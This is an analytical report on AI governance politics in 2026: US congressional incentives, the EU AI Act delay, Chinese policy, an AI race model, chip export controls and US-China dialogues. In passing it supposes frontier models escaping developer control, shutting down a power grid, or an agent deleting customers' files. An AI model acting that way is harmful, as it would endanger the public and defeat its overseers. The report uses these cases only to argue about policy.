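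An issue can matter little nationally and still decide a close race. Jeff Van Drew, a Republican congressman in southern New Jersey, won by 17 points in 2024 but lost to Zack Mullock by three in 2026, after supporting an unpopular data centre in his district. The race would have been tied if 1.5% of voters had switched from Mullock to Van Drew, so opposition to the data centre could have decided it. But Mullock told The New Republic, in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, that he wasn't sure how much it had mattered. The questions he heard most were about whether he would be a decent human being, followed by the cost of living.

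The Democrats' victory had other strong causes. *Parties Are Electable, Not Candidates* (data4democracy, 2026) reports that Democrats turned out at a higher rate than Republicans, and that more voters called corruption crucial to their vote than any other issue. The evidence suggests that AI helped some Democrats but didn't cause the national result.

A vote against a data centre is also a poor guide to what people think about frontier models. Noise and higher electricity bills from a data centre can be a large and visible burden on its neighbours, who can easily organise against it, as Olson would expect. The danger that a model escapes its developer's control falls on everyone and isn't tied to any one place. A town can ban a data centre without changing how companies test their models.

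### Why Congress is slow

Politicians have a reason to protect AI investment even when nobody lobbies them. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that governments depend on businesses to invest, because voters blame politicians when jobs disappear. Companies can therefore influence a policy just because politicians expect them to invest less if it passes.

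The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* calls AI the driving force behind the American economy, although only 26% of voters view it positively. The day after the 2026 midterms, shares in the data-centre companies CoreWeave and Iren fell by about 9% and 11%. Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data-centre capacity, according to International Business Times Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*.

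Members of Congress feel pressure both to guard against AI's dangers and to bring AI business to their districts. At a meeting in April 2026, the Republican Eli Crane asked whether the country might be engineering its own destruction. Another Republican, Eric Burlison, asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms (AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026)).

But the investors were reacting to limits on construction and the prospect of a hostile Congress. A duty to report incidents would hardly affect how many data centres companies build. A law that let officials hold back a new model would worry investors more, because sales of new models are supposed to pay for the data centres. Dependence on AI investment therefore explains the lack of strong rules better than the lack of modest ones.

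Congress's structure helps explain why even modest rules are slow to pass. AI affects research, trade, defence, schools and consumer protection, and a different committee controls each subject, so the Great American AI Act's sponsors divided it into separate bills. A committee's chair usually decides whether a bill gets a hearing, and a chair who gives up a subject loses influence over it.

A single committee for AI could solve part of this problem, but the current committees have reason to resist it. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker of the House in January, had left open the possibility of a special AI panel. In November, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their powers, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee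 on AI.

Politicians also have to divide their time between AI and subjects they think matter more to voters. In April 2026, only 6% of senior congressional staff put AI and data centres among the three issues that would matter most in the midterms, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living (Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026)). Pressure to act on AI had grown by September, when 107 House Democrats asked the Republican Speaker to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards, according to Saxena.

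A bill that gets through the committees usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56 seats, so they will need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override him. Stopping a law in this system is much easier than passing one. That usually helps companies that want fewer rules, but it has also kept them from getting Congress to override state AI laws.

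### How the EU came to delay its high-risk rules

The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan, were due to take effect in August 2026. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, were due a year later. Help Net Security reported that the AI Omnibus moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

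In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules.

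Part of the argument was about competitiveness. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind the United States in technology, partly because of overlapping rules. In September 2025 he recommended pausing the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood.

The more practical argument was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act requires companies to make high-risk systems accurate and secure, and the standards are supposed to explain how. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but the work was still going on that November. Without standards, each company would have had to interpret the law for itself. A bank can pay lawyers to do that more easily than a start-up with 20 employees can.

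More than 100 civil society groups opposed the wider package of digital reforms that included the Omnibus, arguing that it would weaken people's rights. The delay means that people whom an automated system wrongly rejects for a job or a loan will wait longer for protection. It also rewards companies that did little to prepare, at the expense of those that had already spent money on compliance, and may encourage others to put off preparing for the next deadline in the hope of another extension.

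The Commission first proposed linking the start of the rules to the completion of the standards, with the two later dates as a limit. The European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates give companies certainty, but the rules could again take effect before the standards are ready.

The Omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models or the Commission's powers to enforce them. The unfinished standards were a weaker argument for delaying these duties, because developers already had the Code of Practice. Olson's reasoning suggests that European governments also had less reason to seek a delay because they had fewer domestic companies to protect. Thousands of European businesses sell or use high-risk systems, while most frontier developers are American. But in late 2023, when the French developer Mistral had more at stake and was lobbying against strict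 rules, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on the underlying models with codes of conduct.

The delay still affects advanced AI risk. The high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. Most of the AI Act's rules against failures in these systems will now apply 16 months later than planned.

### China's competing goals

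In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, set targets for a programme called "AI Plus", which covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. New smart devices and AI agents are supposed to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. An official who takes these targets seriously will be reluctant to delay an agent for months of safety tests.

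Local governments have their own reasons to hurry. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders were more likely to win promotion if their economies grew faster. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu disputed this in 2012, finding that connections to top leaders mattered more. But even an official who doesn't expect a promotion wants the tax revenue and jobs that a successful company brings.

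Many Chinese cities subsidise AI companies, for example with vouchers for computing power. In March 2026, Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, proposed support for businesses that built on the AI agent OpenClaw, while national agencies were warning about its security. In July 2025, President Xi Jinping had complained that provinces kept choosing the same projects, including AI and computing power, and asked whether all of them needed to. He was concerned about wasted investment, but competing subsidies can also discourage a city from enforcing safety rules strictly.

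The Communist Party also wants to avoid unrest, which AI could cause by spreading banned ideas or putting people out of work. Unemployment among non-students aged 16 to 24 reached 18.9% in August 2025. Under the AI Plus plan, officials are supposed to assess the effect on employment and steer innovation towards fields that create jobs. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised a case in which arbitrators ruled that a company could not dismiss a worker just because AI had taken over the job.

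Concern about stability helps explain why China's rules concentrate on chatbot output. But the need for growth has softened even those rules. The CAC's draft measures for generative AI, published in April 2023, would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. Under the final version, published three months later, companies had to take effective measures to improve the data's quality, and the exemption for research was added. Chinese companies don't publish lobbying totals, so outsiders can't tell how much of this change came from the companies and how much from officials who wanted growth.

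### Captured or convinced?

"Regulatory capture" means that an industry controls the policy meant to regulate it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Opposing sides in the AI debate use this idea. Sacks fears that leading developers will win rules that keep out competitors, while many critics of Trump think the same companies have bought freedom from rules.

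The critics can point to a gap between policy and public opinion. *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (Common Dreams, 2025) reports a poll of 2,257 likely voters in which 74% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats and independents thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. The campaign group Demand Progress commissioned the poll, and a widespread belief that companies have captured policy doesn't prove that they have. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, argues in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that Trump's order against state AI laws defied voters in both Republican and Democratic states.

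Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million during the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Donors often support politicians who already agree with them. Trump, for example, promised a hands-off approach in 2024, and according to Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026), that promise is why many technology leaders moved to his side.

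Officials also have arguments that don't depend on donations. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January that American companies needed regulatory certainty to keep leading the world (Roll Call, *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, who has a graduate degree in AI, wants the United States to stay ahead and has sponsored safety rules for frontier developers. The administration has sometimes acted against a company's interests, as when it restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

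The most useful evidence comes from cases where a politician's donors and voters want different things. The group Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida. Donalds then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed, so donations don't always determine a politician's position. But a company that wants Congress to do nothing may need only a few friendly lawmakers to delay or weaken a bill, and this influence rarely shows up in a vote.

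Shared belief probably explains the general direction of federal policy better than industry capture does, because Trump and his advisers favoured light regulation before most of the industry's money arrived. Industry influence is easier to see in the details. Companies got a shorter review period in Trump's order on frontier models, and Mark Zuckerberg drafted the safety commitments his own company signed.

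Officials who sincerely believe that AI's benefits outweigh its risks may change their minds when the evidence changes, as Vice President JD Vance seems to have done after the White House briefing on Mythos. Officials who depend on the industry's money are more likely to shift when voters or rival donors turn against them for taking it. Both the evidence of danger and the political risk of siding with the industry grew in 2026, so it is hard to tell which led Trump to soften his language on guardrails.

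## Does rivalry between states weaken safety rules?

Rivalry with China has delayed and weakened some American safety measures, including the executive order on frontier models that President Trump put off in May 2026. But it has led both countries to write new controls on AI technology. Governments tend to resist rules that slow their own developers and favour rules that keep technology from a rival.

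The argument against regulating alone has three premises: the country that leads in AI will gain a lasting advantage; safety measures take time, so a country that requires them may lose the lead; and no country can trust its rivals to accept the same delay. If all three are true, each government has a reason to keep its rules weak, even if every government would prefer strict rules everywhere.

The argument that rivalry weakens safety rules fails if any of its three premises is false. If leads in AI are brief, losing one does little harm. If safety measures are quick, a country can adopt them and keep its lead. If rivals will also wait, no country falls behind.

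### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes a similar argument with a mathematical model. Several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

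A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Take two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, neither of which knows how capable either team is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and can expect a payoff of 0.5. But if one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and it can expect

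0.595 × 0.9 = 0.536.

The other team has the same reason to cut. Both keep cutting until the added risk of disaster outweighs the better chance of winning. With *n* teams, they stop at

*s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*) = 1 ÷ (1 × 2) = 0.5.

Half of these races end in disaster, so each team's expected payoff is only 0.25, half of what it would have been if both had stayed safe. The formulas give very different results for other cases.

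| Case | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1, no team knows any capability | 50% |
| The same, but with five teams | 80% |
| The same as the first case, but with *e* = 0.5 | 0% |
| The same as the first case, but with *µ* = 2 | 0% |
| The same as the first case, but each team knows its own capability | 67% |
| The same as the first case, but each team knows both capabilities | 67% |

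Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information about teams' capabilities made the race more dangerous. With that information, a weak team knows it must take risks to win, and a leader with a close rival knows it could lose if it takes many precautions. The model leaves out telling a rival what precautions you take, so this result is not an argument against doing that.

The model is also limited to one race with one winner, in which precautions can only lower a team's chance of finishing first. A reader commenting on *ai arms race*, a page on the forum LessWrong, objected that developers need some safety for their systems to work at all. A company can't sell an agent that deletes its customers' files, for example. The same reader suggested adding to the model a government regulator that could stop every team in its country from skipping precautions. Nobody knows the right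 values of *µ* and *e* for the United States and China, so the percentages are not forecasts.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

The two-team case resembles a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back than if both raced. The two companies in the earlier example were in the same position when each was deciding whether to delay a release by three months.

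A stag hunt is different. Its name comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Each hunter would rather share the stag and would leave only out of fear that the others will leave first. The numbers below are invented payoffs to the first of two countries.

| First country | Second country | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
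|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |
| Holds back | Races | 1 | 1 |

The games differ only in whether a country would rather beat a careful rival or have both countries be careful. A government could well prefer both countries to be careful if it thinks a rushed model might escape and shut down the government's own power grid.

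In the stag hunt, trust can solve the problem. If *p* is the probability that the other country holds back, the first country should hold back when

4*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) > 3*p* + 2 × (1 − *p*),

which is true when *p* is above 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of confidence is enough, because a country that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by racing. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty.

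Outsiders can't easily tell which game the United States and China are playing, because two countries in a stag hunt will also race if they don't trust each other. The two governments do seem to distrust each other. In September 2026, when the heads of American AI companies called for slower development, Trump said that limits on AI would please only China, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea of slowing down as "fearmongering". *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that neither government agreed to any slowdown.

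Many safety measures don't depend on trust between rival states. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, expects each country to reduce some risks for its own security, whatever the other does (*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, 2026). China benefits from stopping a Chinese model from breaking into Chinese hospitals even if American companies take no precautions. Sheehan calls trust between the two countries unrealistic and unnecessary for this kind of work. Distrust is a much bigger obstacle to a long pause in AI development, because a country that paused could lose its lead.

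### China as an argument against American rules

American leaders have cited the race with China to argue against both state and federal AI rules. In November 2025, while trying to override state AI laws, Trump warned that China could "easily catch" the United States unless there was a single federal standard, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025). When reporters asked him in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted some safety measures, but not at the expense of America's edge.

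Trump has also misdescribed the competition. Chinese companies have to test a public chatbot and file it with the government before launch, which no American law requires. Yet Trump said in a November interview that "China has no guardrails", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

Later that month, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). Bloomberg reported the word as "robust" instead of "globalist", which matters because opposing only "globalist" regulation would leave room for American rules.

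Some of the people who promoted the idea of a race had a commercial interest in it. Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in 2025 and the next day took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also cites the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued against safety regulation by calling Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Their argument could still be true, but their interests are a reason to check it.

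The rivalry argument has delayed rules more often than it has stopped them. Trump's concern about the US lead over China delayed the May order by only twelve days, and New York and Illinois passed their frontier laws despite his warnings.

### Does the leader gain a lasting advantage?

Leads in AI have been short-lived so far. In mid-2023, China's best models were far behind American ones. By early 2025, DeepSeek's models were good enough to cut the value of American technology companies by hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*. American companies have since regained some of their advantage, for example with Anthropic's Mythos.

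Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It's also keeping it in line* (2026) cites two assessments of the gap between American and Chinese AI. Stanford University's AI Index called it "effectively closed", while the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put Chinese models months behind. If a rival can catch up in months, coming first brings profits and perhaps a temporary military advantage, but not permanent dominance.

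This could change if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the leader's models made its research ten times as fast, while its rival's research continued at today's pace. The leader would then make five years' worth of progress in six months, and the gap would keep growing. The rival might still copy the results or steal the weights. Whether a lead would grow like this is the most disputed part of the argument, and neither the past few years nor current benchmarks can settle it.

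The American and Chinese governments may also define winning differently. American officials sometimes describe a race to artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can match people at most tasks. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) found that Beijing focused more on using AI in industry and the wider economy. A country that puts AI into its factories a year late loses money, but it can still catch up. By November 2026 the party journal Qiushi was writing about an intelligence explosion, so Chinese thinking may have changed since the RAND paper.

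### How much time does safety cost?

Some safety measures take almost no time away from development. Reporting an incident doesn't stop a company from training its next model. Testing also needs little computing power. Running a model takes about two operations for each parameter for each token, compared with six in training. Suppose the developer of the 500-billion-parameter model from the earlier example gave it a million test tasks of 100,000 tokens each, or 10¹¹ tokens in total. That would take

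2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (10¹¹) = 10²³ FLOP,

which is one three-hundredth of the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that went into training.

The larger burdens of safety rules are the skilled staff they take up and the delays they cause. During a 30-day review before release, a developer can keep working on its next model, so it loses sales more than progress. If it stopped all other work, the review would use up a sixth of a six-month lead. A test that finds a serious problem sets the developer back further, because it then has to fix the model or hold it back. A three-month pause in all development would use up half of a six-month lead.

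Sheehan argues that a country can regulate AI without losing the race, and his best evidence is China. He says China had the most burdensome AI rules in the world for four years and still largely caught up with the United States. But the rules delayed launches and led some companies to give up on generative AI and turn to industrial uses.

Sheehan doesn't think the rules caused China's success. He gives more weight to capital, researchers and computing power. He also credits the way China regulated, because officials could revise its narrow rules quickly and regulators learned about the technology through years of meetings with companies.

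China has regulated AI and remained competitive, so a country can do both. Its record is weaker evidence about rules that could interrupt the training of a frontier model. No country has tried such rules for long enough to show how much they would reduce its ability to compete.

A delay might also reduce the leader's advantage less than it seems. *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China* (Homeland Security Newswire, 2026) argues that slowing American AI would slow Chinese AI too. This is plausible to the extent that Chinese developers copy American methods or train their models on the outputs of American ones. But they also make advances of their own, so an American pause would probably narrow the gap somewhat.

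### Competition from Chinese open-weight models

Chinese open-weight models put a different kind of pressure on American rules, because customers abroad can download them, adapt them and run them on their own computers, often for less than an American company would charge. Chinese companies gave up revenue by publishing their weights but gained users and trust around the world, as ChinaTalk (2026) explains in its analysis of China's draft export controls.

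The Chinese government supports this strategy. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping promised to promote Chinese open-source models and train thousands of AI practitioners across the developing world, according to *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026). The United States has responded to this strategy with a similar one. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the United States to have leading open-weight models, partly because they could become global standards.

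If American safeguards make a closed model less useful, some customers will switch to a model with fewer limits. Hugging Face did this when it investigated the July break-in, and an attacker could switch for the same reason. A rule that covers only American companies therefore reduces the danger less than policymakers expect, and those companies can fairly complain that it loses them business.

This is a good argument against restricting abilities that anyone can already get by downloading a model. It is much weaker for new abilities that only one or two frontier developers have. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, for example, gave defenders a head start, and a few months can be enough to fix many flaws.

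### American pressure on EU rules

The United States has also threatened its allies over their digital rules. In early 2026 David Sacks, then a White House adviser, compared the EU's regulation of online services to a tariff on American companies and suggested that the United States might adjust its tariffs in response, according to The Indian Express' *Europe worries about another Trump blowup, this one on tech* (2026). In July members of Congress urged Trump to open a trade investigation into the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026).

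Later that month the EU fined Google €890 million over its app store and search engine. Trump said an investigation would begin "immediately" and promised a substantial tariff, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. Four months later he apparently had not formally opened it, because the Townhall column *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) urged him to. The American trade office did propose a 15% tariff on EU goods in November, but it based this on excess manufacturing capacity, not digital rules (Frankl, 2026, *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück*).

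None of these threats was mainly about the AI Act. The Commission began enforcing the Act's rules for frontier developers on time, a week or so after the Google dispute. But it has not yet fined anyone under them, and the maximum fine for Google's parent company would be about ten times the fine that provoked Trump in July. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would be a much better test of whether American pressure works. Officials may avoid such a fine for fear of tariffs, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from ordinary caution.

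The EU has its own power over foreign companies because they want to sell there. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argued that companies often follow EU rules worldwide because making one product for every market is cheaper than making several. A frontier developer that improves a model's safeguards for Europe may well keep them elsewhere. Several large American developers also signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice.

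A company can also keep its products out of places with strict rules. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next model in the EU, one that handled images as well as text, because the rules there were too unpredictable. Staying out is easier for a company that gives its models away than for one that would lose a large share of its revenue. But each company that stays out makes European politicians more worried about falling behind.

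### Chip controls as a safety tool and a weapon

Export controls limit what companies may sell or send abroad. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chips suit this kind of control because only a handful of companies make them and they are harder to copy than files.

Supporters see the controls as a way to protect the American lead. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that the controls were important to the country's technological, economic and security advantages (Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*). The controls also seem to limit what Chinese companies can train. ChinaTalk, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by October, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws.

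A longer lead can also give the leader time for safety. In the race model, when both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.6. If chip controls increase the lead to 0.4 and change nothing else, safety rises to 0.8. But the controls may also make the rivals more hostile. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.4, and a disaster is more likely than it would be without the controls.

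The calculation also assumes that the leader spends its extra time on precautions. No American law requires this, so companies could use the time to develop more powerful models instead. Chip controls are therefore a stronger safety measure when a country also has strict rules for its own developers.

### What happened to the H200

In December 2025 Trump relaxed the controls by agreeing to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January the Commerce Department began judging applications for such exports case by case instead of refusing them by default. The conditions included a 25% tariff, testing in the United States, and a cap on exports at half the quantity sold to American customers (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?*, 2026).

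| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 11 May 2026 | The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped |
| August | Tencent and ByteDance each receive 10,000 H200s, for use only in Hong Kong |
| Early November | About 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China |
| 16 November | The Commerce Department restricts Chinese developers' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres |
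| 17 November | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China |

The May figure comes from licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026) reported the August shipments.

After the US relaxed its rules on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, the Chinese government did most to keep the chips out. Chinese companies held back from buying after guidance from their government, which wanted them to use domestic chips and worried that the American ones had hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Nvidia gave no reason for stopping its shipments.

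The H200 decision is hard to reconcile with the argument that America can't adopt safety rules because of competition with China. The administration postponed a voluntary review of frontier models to protect the country's lead, but it also approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of powerful chips to the country's main rival. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, said that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. Sales to China pay for Nvidia's research and take customers from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. But the administration was still willing to risk part of the lead for a commercial and strategic benefit, and a safety rule could be worth a similar risk.

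### The bills in the defence package

Congress has moved towards tighter controls on chip sales. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leader to approve adding three bills to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package.

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues had described the ban in an updated text as permanent. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips.
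- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips or check where they are.
- The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking equipment to China, then impose controls on foreign companies.

Support for the export-control bills grew after a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for allegedly supplying restricted chips to China. By early November, the White House had given lawmakers technical advice and added provisions to the AI Overwatch Act but had not endorsed the bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

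Critics warn that the bills could strengthen China's chip industry. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. The article reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

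The comparison is fair, but American controls did not necessarily cause Huawei's growth. Beijing wanted domestic chips for its own reasons and kept H200s out even when American officials allowed their export, so looser controls might not have kept Chinese customers.

### China's draft controls on AI technology

China proposed export controls of its own on 16 October 2026. The draft would restrict or ban exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or other core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests:

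- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

A Chinese trade rule includes a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same number that Biden's 2023 order and California's SB 53 used earlier for safety reports. According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model had reached that threshold by 20 October, but four, including Kimi K3, had at least 2 trillion parameters.

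China's Commerce Ministry gave safety as its reason for the proposed AI export controls. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the ministry said that criminals and other hostile groups could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure, and that AI must remain under human control. ChinaTalk found that many of the controls would also protect Chinese companies' intellectual property. They would make it harder for a foreign company to buy a Chinese AI firm, as Meta tried to do with the start-up Manus before Beijing had the deal reversed.

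A licence requirement for exporting weights could let Chinese officials stop a dangerous open-weight model before it leaves the country, which they can't do under the filing rules. But the draft includes no test for dangerous abilities, and the ministry promised simpler procedures for open-source technology, such as automatic licences. The draft also exempts companies that let foreign customers use a model online without receiving the weights. A Chinese model that is good at hacking could therefore still reach users abroad.

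The draft may even increase the risk in the short term. It doesn't cover technology that is already public, so a company with a large model nearly ready has a reason to publish the weights before the final rule takes effect, which would leave less time for testing.

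## Can agreements between governments ease the rivalry?

Agreements could ease the rivalry over AI, but those in place by early December 2026 gave neither the United States nor China much reason to stop racing. The two countries had agreed to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of AI incidents. Neither had accepted a limit on how powerful its models may become, and agreements with more members didn't set one either.

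### What an agreement would need

An agreement that limits AI needs a shared definition of what it limits, a way to detect breaches and a cost for breaking it. The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows how these work together. Suppose its payoffs are monthly, and two countries promise to hold back for ten months. If both keep the promise, each gets 3 a month, or 30 in total. A country that races in secret gets 4 a month until its rival finds out after *m* months. From then on both race and get 2 a month, so the cheat's total is

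4*m* + 2 × (10 − *m*) = 20 + 2*m*.

This is more than 30 only if *m* is above 5. Even though no court can fine it for cheating, a country that expects its rival to notice within three months would do better to keep its promise, because the agreement would then end.

The example assumes that cheating brings no lasting advantage. If six months of secret work gave a country a lead that its rival could never close, the rival would gain little from discovering it. The definition matters too, because a country accused of cheating can always say it understood a vague promise differently.

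If the two countries are in a stag hunt instead, reliable information about each other's conduct may be enough.

### From Geneva to Lima

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The talks made no meaningful progress, and the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

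When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. China's official summary made the same point, Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never said this before.

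It is unclear how much the Geneva talks contributed to the nuclear statement. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* says they produced it, but Asia Financial reported that the talks were not believed to have covered nuclear decisions.

The statement has no means of inspection, but it may not need one, because neither president has an obvious reason to want a machine to start a nuclear war. Its narrow wording is a bigger weakness. A president could still receive an AI-generated warning of incoming missiles and, with ten minutes to decide, may have little choice but to believe it. According to Concordia AI's summary of his views, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He wants the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines and bring in other nuclear powers.

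### The three meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The table compares what each government said about AI after these three meetings and the two in 2024.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | What exists in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to American technology restrictions | Separate summaries with different emphases |
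| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Separate summaries that agree |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described planned talks on AI "protocols" | The presidents agreed to launch a dialogue between governments | A Chinese announcement; the White House fact sheet leaves out AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on "super intelligence", with the next exchange by November, and an incident channel | A dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and an incident channel | Separate statements that agree on almost everything but the name |
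| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails", and humans involved in military decisions | Closer coordination on safety risks, with AI always under human control | A Chinese summary of Xi's remarks; nothing on military decisions |

After the May meeting, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) listed 200 Boeing aircraft and renewed access for American beef but didn't mention AI. Bessent still called the AI talks one of the meeting's most important achievements. He said on television that the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

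Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen. On 20 September he met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng's team in New York. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue and described it as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

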